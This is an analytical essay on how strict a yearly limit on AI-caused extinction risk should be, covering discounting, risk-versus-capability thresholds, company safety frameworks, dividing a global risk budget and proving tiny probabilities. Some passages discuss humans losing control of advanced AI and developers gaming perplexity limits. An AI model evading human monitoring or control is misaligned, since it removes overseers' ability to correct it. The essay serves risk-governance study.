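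This is a good reason not to insist on a limit of 1 in 100 billion for AI while nuclear war and engineered diseases remain far more dangerous. It is a weaker reason to fix a looser limit permanently. A risk from AI that is acceptable next to today's other dangers would become the main threat if people brought those dangers under control, which advanced AI might well help them do.

The same paper questions whether the future will be as populous as longtermists expect. Most demographers expect the world's population to start falling by about 2100, perhaps permanently. The economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears estimate that if fertility settled at 1.8 children per woman, no more than about 30 billion people would live in the future. Extinction now would then mean the loss of about 38 billion lives, including the 8 billion people killed, and limits based on expected deaths would have to be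 only about five times stricter. With Kent's figure of 10¹⁷ lives, they would have to be more than ten million times stricter.

However, fertility projections over thousands of years are hardly reliable. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that even if a huge population had only a 1% chance, the expected number of future people would fall by only a factor of 100. That makes little difference to numbers as large as Kent's.

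Even a small chance of lasting a long time requires a very low yearly risk. To have a 1-in-100-million chance of surviving a billion years, humanity would need to keep the risk below about 2 in a million per century, or 1 in 54 million a year. Someone who expects a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 forever therefore can't also count on a billion years of descendants.

### People who would never be born

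Some philosophers think there is no moral reason to create people merely because their lives would be good. On this *neutral* view, extinction is bad for those it kills but not for the people it prevents from existing. Bostrom considered a version of this view in 2003, on which extinction would cut about 40 years from the average living person's life, a harm he put in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease. Reducing the risk would then be very important but would not override everything else.

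Even on a neutral view, people killed by a catastrophe in the year 5000 count as victims, just as people killed today would. The view leaves out only the generations who would have come after them. It therefore supports a constant yearly limit, based on expected deaths or on the risk to each person.

As Bostrom notes, almost anything people do changes who meets whom and when they conceive, so different policies lead to different people being born. On the strictest person-affecting views, hardly anyone alive in the year 5000 could complain that a safer regime would have been better for them, because they would not have existed under it. Taken at face value, this would excuse almost any long-term harm, including buried radioactive waste that leaks after a thousand years. Few regulators would accept that, and HSE didn't when it aimed to protect future people from radiation as well as people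 today.

Longtermists reply that neutrality gets Parfit's comparison wrong, because it implies that a war that kills everyone is only about 1% worse than one that kills 99%. Some defenders of neutrality would answer that extinction is also bad for the living because it leaves their projects unfinished, much as Scheffler argued. That makes extinction worse by a moderate factor, but not by a factor of millions. Whether the extinction limit should be near 1 in 100 billion or thousands of times looser therefore depends heavily on whether creating good lives counts.

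### Discounting

If people discount the future by a rate *d* each year simply because it is later, a future with a yearly extinction risk *h* is worth about 1/(*h* + *d*) years, so *d* has the same effect as extra extinction risk. If *d* is 1%, eliminating a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 adds only 1% to the value of the future. A regime that used this rate would have little reason to reduce the risk much below 1 in 10,000 for the sake of later generations.

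But a 1% rate also implies that a death a thousand years from now matters about 21,000 times less than a death today. Thorstad notes that many philosophers find it hard to see why the date of a benefit should change its importance. He suggests that opponents of longtermism don't need this kind of discounting, because the chance that humanity will be gone by then is already a reason to count distant benefits for less.

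Discounting future people by the chance that they will never exist makes sense for someone deciding whether to save money for the year 3000, but not for someone setting the risk limit, because the risk they allow would help justify itself. A government that ran a 1% yearly risk could argue that people in 500 years hardly matter, since they will probably never exist, and conclude that a 1% yearly risk is fine. Ng illustrates the same point with a bushfire example.

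### Tiny probabilities

If the future could hold 10²³ people or more, even a tiny chance of saving it outweighs any ordinary benefit. Bentham's Bulldog gives a 0.01% chance to an estimate that 10⁵² happy people could live in the future. Reducing the risk of extinction by 1 in 10²⁰ would then create 10²⁸ extra lives on average. Philosophers call letting such tiny probabilities decide everything *fanaticism*, and many people think reasoning that does this must contain a mistake.

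Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that the alternatives are also unattractive. On a *reckless* theory, we should give up a sure good, however great, for a tiny chance of something good enough. On a *timid* theory, we should sometimes pass up an enormous possible gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Timid theories also make the best choice depend on events in remote regions of space and time that nobody can affect.

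A simpler response is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off, as regulators do with *de minimis* levels. In the eighteenth century the Marquis de Condorcet suggested a cut-off of about 1 in 100,000, the mathematician Émile Borel later suggested 1 in a million, and the philosopher Bradley Monton has suggested 5 in 10¹⁶. Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill reply that society's odds of affecting the long-term future are much better than Monton's cut-off. They think $1 billion of well-chosen spending has at least a 1-in-100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe. They compare this with wearing a helmet on a 35-mile cycle ride, where the risk of death is about 1 in a million. Thorstad answers that the odds shrink quickly once longtermists multiply them by the chances that the danger will pass, that the future is huge and that their moral theory is right.

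Fanaticism is a problem for the case for cutting the risk by a trillionth for the sake of 10⁵² people. It is much less of a problem for the case against accepting a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year forever, because the chance of extinction would then reach 63% in ten thousand years. People who refuse to act on tiny probabilities can still object to a chance that large. At 1 in 100 billion a year, the total risk stays below 1 in a million for about 100,000 years, and someone who applied Borel's threshold to that whole period could reasonably decline to reduce the risk further.

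### Managing the risk or ending it

If a lasting risk is unacceptable, people have to end it, and that may be dangerous in itself. They might, for example, have to build a superintelligent system to enforce safety on everyone else, without being sure that they could control it. Suppose ending the danger carries a one-time chance *q* of extinction and leaves no risk afterwards. Managing it instead at a yearly risk *h* uses up the same chance of survival after

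*T* = −ln(1 − *q*)/*h* years

| One-time risk of ending the danger | Managing at 1 in 1,000 a year | Managing at 1 in 10,000 a year | Managing at 1 in a million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 years | 100 years | 10,000 years |
| 10% | 105 years | 1,050 years | 105,000 years |
| 50% | 693 years | 6,930 years | 693,000 years |

If the yearly risk is 1 in 10,000, taking a 1% risk to end the danger is no worse than managing it for a century, and taking a 10% risk is no worse than managing it for about 1,050 years.

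Whether a one-time risk is better than a lasting one depends on how far ahead people look and what they want from the future. Some might care only whether humanity survives to the end of the period, while others might count every year of survival, so that a catastrophe in the last year would be much less bad than one in the first. The table gives the highest one-time risk worth taking on each view when the alternative is a continuing risk of 1 in 10,000 a year.

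| How far ahead people look | Only reaching the end counts | Every year of survival counts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 years | 9.5% | 4.8% |
| 10,000 years | 63% | 37% |
| A million years | almost 100% | 99% |

Whether someone should take a gamble with a 10% chance of catastrophe can depend on whether they look a century ahead, in which case they should refuse, or ten thousand years ahead, in which case they should accept. Taken to its limit, the longtermist argument implies accepting a 99% chance of killing everyone if the only alternative is holding the risk at 1 in 10,000 a year for a million years. Most people would see that as a reason to distrust the argument or to look harder for other options. The gamble would also expose everyone alive at the time to almost certain death, which no limit on individual risk would allow.

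The case for ending the danger also weakens if some risk remains afterwards. If the one-time risk is 10% and the remaining yearly risk is 1 in 20,000, half the managed level, humanity's chance of survival takes about 2,100 years to overtake its chance under the managed regime, compared with 1,050 years if no risk remains. If the remaining risk is 1 in 11,000, it takes about 11,600 years. Over an unlimited future in which every year counts, taking the one-time risk *q* is worthwhile only if it cuts the yearly risk by a larger fraction than *q*, so a 10% one-time risk has to remove more than a tenth of the yearly risk.

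Bostrom's rule of thumb for such choices, *maxipok*, is to maximize the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. Some longtermists reject this rule, and Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against it. In Thorstad's model, the future's value depends on the value of each century, *v*, as well as the risk, *r*. If a single all-powerful enforcer halved the value of every later century, the expected loss would be as great as from a 50% chance of extinction. A managed regime with many independent governments might be riskier but leave people freer to improve it.

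The comparison gives a very different result for a recoverable catastrophe. A 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of losing 800 million people amounts to 80,000 expected deaths a year. Taking a 10% risk of extinction to end that danger would mean 800 million expected deaths at once, as many as the yearly risk would cause in 10,000 years, even without counting future generations. Longtermists would count them, so they would almost always prefer to keep managing the yearly risk.

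People can also manage the danger while they make a launch safer, then end it by launching. Another year of management is worthwhile if it lowers the one-time launch risk by more than the risk it adds. In Bostrom's example, the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. If managing the danger carries a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, waiting about 50 years gives the lowest total risk, around 0.6%. At 1 in 1,000 a year, the best wait is just under 30 years and the total is about 4%. Both waits are far longer than the eight months that Bostrom found best for people now alive.

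Research might also stall. If the one-time risk stopped falling at 10%, each further year of management would add to the total risk without making the exit any safer, and people would have to choose between taking the one-time risk and living with the yearly risk for as long as it lasted.

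## Limits for AI, and who sets and shares them

The highest acceptable yearly risk of extinction could be anywhere from 1 in 41 to less than 1 in 10²², depending on the method. AI companies have mostly avoided choosing a figure. Their limits are based on what an AI system can do, so a company can stay within them without anyone knowing how much risk remains.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

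A *risk threshold* limits how likely a harm of a given severity may be. American aviation guidance, for example, allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely. A *capability threshold* describes something an AI system can do, such as guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. A developer whose system crosses it has to add safeguards or stop. Some regulators also use *compute thresholds*, which are based on how much computation went into training. The EU's AI Act puts general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations in a "systemic risk" category. Koessler and colleagues regard compute as only a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look.

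Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are better in principle than capability thresholds, because a system's danger also depends on how many malicious people can use it, how determined they are and how well society has prepared. But testers can measure a model's capabilities much more reliably than anyone can estimate its risk, so the group recommended a compromise in 2024. A company would choose a risk threshold, model the ways its system could cause harm, and find the capabilities that would push the risk over the threshold. It would then base its decisions mainly on whether a system had those capabilities, which would trigger safeguards.

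Here is how that might work, with invented numbers. Suppose people want the yearly risk of an engineered disease that kills 800 million to stay below 1 in 200,000, which is what the American reactor goal would allow. Ten groups try to make such a disease each year, and one success in a thousand spreads that far. If an AI model gives each group an extra chance *p* of succeeding, it adds a yearly risk of

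10 × *p* × 0.001 = *p*/100

This stays under the limit as long as *p* is below 1 in 2,000. The capability threshold is the level of biological skill at which the model's help to a group would bring *p* to 1 in 2,000. If the number of groups doubled, *p* would have to stay below 1 in 4,000, even for the same model. A permanent regime would have to keep redoing this calculation, because under a fixed capability threshold the risk would change as the world does.

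Koessler and colleagues found that companies focused more on whether a capability *could* cause a disaster than on how likely it was to do so. Thresholds set this way can be too strict or too loose, and a company might unknowingly tolerate far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons.

Risk thresholds also have a serious weakness. A company that must keep its risk estimate below a limit has a reason to produce low estimates. Choosing the limit in advance stops people from changing it to fit the estimate, but they can still lower the estimate.

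### What companies and the EU have adopted

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They could base these thresholds on capabilities, estimated risk or other factors, and the leading companies mostly chose capabilities.

Their progress since then has been modest. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of about 4% for setting a risk tolerance. The developer had promised to keep risks to an "acceptable" level without defining it, and had no criteria for the risk that its systems might pursue the wrong goals. The company had said that the science of AI risk assessment was still developing. The graders agreed, but replied that it was already operating with some tolerance and might as well state it, preferably as a probability and an amount of harm.

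OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Both reference events would exceed this many times over, but the framework does not specify how unlikely they must be.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, doesn't set a yearly probability either. Each company that signs defines and justifies the risk it will accept, mainly through tiers based on capabilities. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, note that the code also calls on companies to model systemic risks. They consider this essential because a capability score is an input to a risk model and can't replace the model's result.

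Touzet and colleagues suggest going further. Developers would model how their systems could cause harm, independent experts would audit these risk models, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance. They leave the choice of limits to democratic deliberation. They also found that all five industries they surveyed, from nuclear power to finance, combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against the worst events. Engineers can't yet give such guarantees for AI, because nobody designs the inner workings of a modern AI model piece by piece.

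### Limits on how capable AI becomes

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on "common limits" and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Altman and Brockman took up the idea eight days later. They would measure capability mainly by *perplexity*, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions of the next piece of text are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely options. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called *loss*, instead. Halving perplexity lowers loss by 0.69.

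Constantin reports that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The post doesn't specify where that threshold should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Faisal (2026) adds in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published scores because the company calculates them on its internal code.

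Perplexity is a poor basis for a limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think the limits would do some good but less than other ways of slowing AI down. They point out that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would presumably score badly on ordinary text, so the developer could stay within the limit while making it more capable in every way that matters. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures and welcomed shared measures. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Loss doesn't measure that later stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems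 and carry out tasks.

Even a perfect measure of capability would not determine the risk, which also depends on safeguards. A series of capability limits could still allow a large total risk, because each step up adds its own chance of catastrophe. So people still need to decide how much risk to take at each step, and that amount has to shrink with each step.

Capability limits have an advantage over every method based on deaths, because they could prevent a permanent loss of control in which nobody dies. Altman and Brockman argue that humans might be unable to control even perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding.

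The physicist Max Tegmark's "Compton constant" is the probability that people lose control of highly advanced AI. According to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), he put it at 90% and urged companies to calculate it before releasing such systems, as physicists calculated the risk of the first nuclear test beforehand. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, studies when weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones. The Compton constant is an estimate and doesn't set how low the probability must be before a company may go ahead, whereas Compton reportedly said how much risk would have made him stop.

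### Who could set the limit

Companies know their own systems best and can act quickly. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026, and Amodei said in November that Anthropic was delaying work on its next generation by at least six weeks. But a company that sets its own limit gains from making it loose, while the rest of the world bears nearly all the risk. A careful company may also lose ground to careless ones, and OpenAI described its pause as costly for that reason.

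Some AI company leaders want outside control. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports Pachocki's view that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) reports Amodei's warning that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves.

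Governments normally set the risk limits for dangerous technologies. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, compared nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. In all four, public agencies commonly define how much risk is acceptable, companies have to show that their products are safe enough, and inspectors check. Oversight of AI has relied mostly on voluntary commitments. Koessler and colleagues also think regulators have the most legitimacy to define risk thresholds. Voters can replace a government that chooses badly, and a regulator can consult the public, as the NRC did over its safety goals.

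Survey questions about AI risk would need careful wording. A 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of extinction sounds small, but it amounts to a 63% chance within ten thousand years, which sounds intolerable. A fair survey would give people both figures, along with the benefits they might lose under a stricter limit.

*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five elements that Amodei wants in US legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit to stop AI from taking over its own development, and measures to pace the most advanced systems. Such a law would produce much better evidence, but regulators would still need a number to judge it against. Amodei also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and doesn't want companies to escape lawsuits merely by complying with it. Mowshowitz agrees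 on both points, though he considers Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate". Lawsuits can deter companies from causing ordinary harm, but not from causing extinction.

National regulators are less well placed to deal with a worldwide risk. Behrens and Özcan note that France sets its limit for reactor failure at 1 in 100,000 a year, a tenth of the American figure. The two countries can accept this difference because a reactor accident does most of its damage nearby. A country with strict AI rules gets little protection from them if another country allows a global catastrophe. And if twenty countries each permitted a risk of 1 in a million a year, people everywhere would face a total risk of 1 in 50,000 a year.

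An international body could set the total risk allowed worldwide. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that Altman and Pachocki have proposed an organisation that could coordinate the leading AI projects and slow them when necessary. The nearest model, the International Atomic Energy Agency, would not be strong enough, because many of its safety standards are not binding and it leaves specific risk limits to national authorities. That works for reactors, but for AI it would leave nobody responsible for the worldwide total.

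A stronger body would have its own legitimacy problems, because some member governments would not represent their people and the countries with the leading AI companies would probably dominate it. The most defensible arrangement may be for governments to agree on a worldwide ceiling, divide it among themselves and enforce their own shares. Each could choose to use less than its share.

### Dividing a total among many developers

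Dam safety shows how easily total risk can be overlooked. The Bureau of Reclamation tracks risk for each facility, but it does not add up the risk from all the dams on a river, or the risk to a city below the point where two rivers meet. If ten dams stood upstream of such a city and each just met the guideline of 1 in a million a year, the city would face a yearly risk of about 1 in 100,000. Tracking each dam separately is reasonable for an agency deciding which one to repair next, but nobody is setting a limit on the total risk to the city.

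For AI, the whole world is in the city's position. Suppose governments agree on a worldwide limit of 1 in a million a year, and developers make 200 major releases a year. Equal shares give

0.000001 ÷ 200 = 0.000000005, or 5 in a billion for each release

That is 1 in 200 million.

A model's share has to cover all the risk it poses over its lifetime. Suppose each model stays in use for five years, so that 1,000 are in use at once. If each could carry a risk of 5 in a billion every year, the total would be 5 in a million a year, five times the limit. If the 5 in a billion covers all five years, each model can carry only 1 in a billion a year, and the total is 1 in a million. Models published for anyone to copy are harder to fit into this scheme because nobody can withdraw them. Even a small yearly risk from each would add up for as long as people used the copies.

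The table divides some of the earlier limits among 200 releases a year.

| Worldwide limit | Share per release, extinction | Share per release, 800 million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| British ceiling on individual risk | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 200,000 |
| US goal for prompt death | 1 in 400 million | 1 in 40 million |
| US dam guideline with its floor | 1 in 200 million | 1 in 200 million |
| 1% budget over a billion years | 1 in 20 trillion | 1 in 200 billion |
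| British F-N line | 1 in 160 trillion | 1 in 16 trillion |

The British ceiling is the loosest of these limits, but dividing it among releases gives each one a limit almost as strict as the American goal was for the whole world.

Equal shares are probably the wrong way to divide the worldwide limit, because most releases pose hardly any danger of a world catastrophe. If 190 of them could each be shown to pose a risk of 1 in 10 billion, together they would use only 2% of the limit. The ten most advanced systems could then have about 1 in 10 million each, twenty times an equal share. A regulator could also auction the shares, so that developers who expected the greatest gains would pay for the right to impose more risk. The proceeds could help fund the yearly dividend that would compensate everyone for bearing the risk.

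One careless developer can push the total risk far over the worldwide limit. If 199 releases each carried a risk of 5 in a billion and one carried a risk of 1 in 10,000, the total would be about a hundred times the limit. Inspectors should therefore spend most of their time looking for the few developers far over their share. Developers might also split one release into several to get more shares, so a limit for each company or country would be harder to evade than a limit for each release.

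### Marginal risk

AI developers often prefer to look at *marginal risk*, meaning the risk a system adds to what would exist without it:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

"Without it" is called the *baseline*, and it usually includes search engines, textbooks and rival AI systems. The difficulty is that the baseline moves. If every new model becomes part of the baseline for the next, each can add a little and pass. With 20 releases that each add 10% to the last baseline, the risk becomes

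1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7 times what it was

If 20 releases each raised the current risk by 10%, a yearly risk of 1 in a million would rise to about 1 in 150,000. With 200 releases a year that each added 1%, the risk would multiply by about 7.3 in a year. If each developer had to measure its 10% against the *original* baseline, 20 releases would triple the risk, which is much slower growth but still too much. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, developers use inconsistent baselines, so their claims about marginal risk are hard to compare or add together.

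A moving baseline also gives rivals an excuse. Once one company has released a dangerous model, another can truthfully argue that its own equally dangerous model adds very little risk. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These conditions are sensible, but they still allow standards to fall whenever the least careful developer releases such a system.

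The case for judging models by their marginal risk is still strong. If a model adds no danger, blocking it means giving up its benefits without making anyone safer. Added risk is also easier to measure than total risk. Researchers can give one group of volunteers an AI model and another group only the internet, then compare how far each gets with a dangerous task, but they can't run an experiment to find the total yearly risk of catastrophe. An absolute limit might also lead a regulator to reject a system that would replace a more dangerous one, or help people defend against it, because the world was already over the limit. Fischhoff's view that people choose among options, each with its own risks, also supports using marginal risk.

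Regulators could use marginal risk to compare releases while keeping a fixed limit on total risk. American air pollution law works similarly where the air is already clean. Regulators set a baseline and a fixed limit on how far pollution may rise above it. Each large new plant uses up part of the allowed increase, and when none is left, a company that wants to build has to find reductions elsewhere.

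To copy this for AI, someone would have to estimate the total risk. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, offer a method for estimating a system's absolute risk. Because the evidence is thin, they place the probability in broad bands, for example one for each power of ten. Such bands would reveal a developer whose risk was a hundred times too high, but could miss twenty releases that together raised the risk 6.7 times, since the risk could stay within one band. Regulators would therefore also have to track the small increases. If the total were already over the limit, they could approve only releases that reduced it.

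## Whether a very small probability can be shown

Anyone who enforces a limit on the yearly risk of catastrophe needs evidence that the risk is below it. The simplest evidence is a long record without a catastrophe, but for very small limits the record would have to be impossibly long.

### What a quiet record proves

If the yearly risk is *h*, the chance of *n* quiet years in a row is (1 − *h*)^n. Statisticians usually rule out any value of *h* that would have made the record less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − *h*)^n equal to 0.05 gives

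h ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Hellman's range for nuclear war, up to 6% a year after fifty years of peace, is this *rule of three* with *n* = 50. To show in the same way that a risk is below 1 in a million a year, people would need about three million quiet years, roughly ten times the age of the oldest known *Homo sapiens* fossils.

The record for AI is short. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and four years without a catastrophe rule out only a yearly risk above about 53%. (This figure comes from the exact formula, because the approximation is too crude for so few years.) Reactor operators gather evidence faster, because 400 reactors running for a year add 400 reactor-years to the record. An AI regime adds only one year of evidence per year, because there is only one world.

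The rule also assumes that the risk stays the same throughout the record, which is reasonable for asteroids but not for AI.

### Estimates built from parts

When engineers can't wait for accidents to happen, they calculate the risk from smaller failures they have seen. An *event tree* starts with something going wrong, such as a power cut at a reactor, and branches at each safeguard depending on whether it works. A *fault tree* works backwards from the failure of one safeguard to the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it.

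Suppose a reactor loses outside power once in ten years and has two backup generators, each of which fails to start one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all power is

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000 a year

Suppose that one generator failure in ten has a cause that also disables the other generator. The result rises to about 1 in 10,000, although neither generator has become less reliable. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power and the tsunami that followed flooded backup generators. Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?*, argue that the standard calculation can't account for this kind of link between the event that starts an accident and the equipment meant to stop it. They conclude that the usual assumptions make the estimates too low.

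#### Predicted and actual accidents

Reactors are the best place to check such estimates. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) reports 3 to 5 core-damage accidents, depending on how one counts the three damaged reactors at Fukushima, in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years. The NRC's benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year implies one, or perhaps two.

This gap is weaker evidence than it looks. If Fukushima counts as one accident, a true rate of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year would produce three or more accidents in 15,000 reactor-years about 19% of the time. Counting its three meltdowns separately makes the benchmark look much worse, but one tsunami caused all three, so they aren't independent evidence. The comparison is more troubling for expensive accidents, because the same study finds that safety analysts underestimated the frequency of events costing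 more than a billion dollars by about a factor of a hundred.

Reactor makers have published much lower figures for newer designs. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, by the anti-nuclear group WISE International, quotes Areva's estimate of one core-damage accident every 1.6 million years per EPR reactor. The physicist M. V. Ramana calls such estimates misleading. Confirming Areva's figure from experience would take nearly five million reactor-years without a core-damage accident.

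In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) tried to improve the statistics by compiling more than three times as many accidents as studies that relied on the official international severity scale. According to WISE, they think statistical studies have "almost universally" found that the engineers' method underestimates the risk.

Defenders of the engineers' method object that no two plants are the same. They argue that engineers changed reactors because of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, so that accident is weak evidence about a reactor built today. This is a fair objection to using a worldwide average for one plant. But an event tree contains only the accidents that its builders thought of, while the historical record also includes accidents they did not think of.

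#### Near misses

Analysts can learn more from the record by counting accidents that almost happened. The NRC's precursor programme, which published its first results in 1982, estimates the chance that each reported incident would have gone on to damage the core, given what had already failed. *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (2021) uses generic plant models for this kind of analysis. Suppose 100 reactors report four serious incidents in a year, none of which damages a core. If three had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so and one had a 1 in 200 chance, the chances add up to 0.008. Dividing by 100 reactors gives a rough core damage rate of 1 in 12,500 per reactor per year.

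Near misses can also expose a bad model quickly, whereas waiting for the accident itself might take thousands of years. Suppose a regulator is 90% sure of a model in which serious near misses happen once in fifty years, and 10% sure of a rival model in which they happen once in five. If three happen in the next ten years, her confidence in the first model should fall to about 5%.

The weak point is the last step, from near miss to disaster. Nuclear engineers can estimate its probability by testing pumps and valves. Hellman had to guess when he put the chance that a major crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10% to 50%. Nobody has ever seen the last step to human extinction happen.

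### The chance that the argument is wrong

A calculated risk holds only if the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for the event that the safety argument is sound, and split the true risk into two parts:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only the risk if its argument is sound. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also 1 in 1,000. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw.

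For an AI regime, suppose the chance of a flaw is again 1 in 1,000, and that if the argument is flawed the yearly risk is 1 in 100. The second part of the formula is

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000 a year

The total can't be lower than that, even if the safety report puts the risk at one in a trillion. This minimum is below the British ceiling for extinction but twenty times the American reactor goal. To meet a stricter limit, the regime would have to be more confident in its argument. The table shows how confident it would have to be, assuming a yearly risk of 1 in 100 if the argument is flawed.

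| Limit | Quiet years needed to show it, extinction | Largest chance of a flaw, extinction | Largest chance of a flaw, 800 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| British ceiling on individual risk | 30,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| US goal for prompt death | 6 million | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| US dam guideline with its floor | 3 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% budget over a billion years | 300 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 million |
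| British F-N line | 2.4 trillion | 1 in 8 billion | 1 in 800 million |

#### How often experts get things wrong

Nobody has good statistics on mistakes in risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues collected error rates from related work. Scientists retract about 6 in 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database, but a statistical model suggests the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, although lives depend on it. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results were flawed, mostly because of rounding and copying mistakes.

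Experts also leave things out of their calculations. In 1954 American weapon designers expected their Castle Bravo bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers had neglected a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy.

The safety argument for the RHIC collider also had a flaw. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the argument overlooked the survival bias that also affects estimates of the natural extinction rate. They corrected for this and still got a risk below 1 in 10¹² a year, so the conclusion held. Dar and colleagues had needed about 30 steps to derive their bound on the risk from evidence about exploding stars. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the risk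 they calculated.

That case also suggests the best objection to the formula. Flawed arguments often have true conclusions, so the chance of catastrophe given a flaw might be tiny. Ord and colleagues admit that this chance is the hardest number to estimate. They also answer the complaint that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil. No plausible mechanism connects a pencil to the end of the world, so dropping it is no more likely to cause a disaster than not dropping it. Colliders are somewhere between pencils and AI. People can describe several ways for AI to cause a catastrophe. One Anthropic researcher's public forecast implies a yearly risk of roughly 1 in 100 in the absence of a sound safety argument.

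#### One argument or many

The possible flaw adds less risk over a long period than the yearly figure suggests. Whether the argument is flawed does not change from year to year, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw can add at most 1 in 1,000 to the total risk over all time. That is a tenth of a 1% budget for the whole future. A century without a catastrophe would also lower the chance of a flaw from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,700.

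But this holds only if the regime keeps relying on the same argument. If developers replace their systems every year and need a new safety argument each time, each with its own 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the 1 in 100,000 risk recurs every year. Over ten thousand years, the total risk is nearly 10%. A regime that froze its technology would therefore find it much easier to show it was safe than one that kept improving it.

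A second argument helps if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Ord and colleagues praise a 2008 analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider for working this way. It argued that any black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't would be unlikely to shed their electric charge, and that even stable neutral ones would grow too slowly to matter, since otherwise certain old stars would have vanished. Ord and colleagues also recommend that other teams repeat the calculations, and that a "red" team try to prove there is a danger while a "blue" team assesses it. Independent arguments would be hard to get for AI. For example, two arguments that both assume a model behaves in the real world as it does under testing would both fail if that assumption were wrong.

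### Forecasts of AI catastrophe

Since nobody has a long record or a reliable fault tree for AI, the available numbers are mostly forecasts. They refer to different events and periods, so they need converting before comparing them with a limit. If the total risk over *T* years is *p*, the average yearly rate is −ln(1 − *p*)/*T*.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs a panel of AI experts. In May and June 2026 the median expert gave a 0.3% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines such a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. This nearly matches the smaller reference event, but also includes anything worse.

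In September the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard on which four leading AI models forecast the probability of a similar catastrophe. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives their median forecast as 0.01% within twelve months, 0.47% by the end of 2030 and 6% by the end of 2050.

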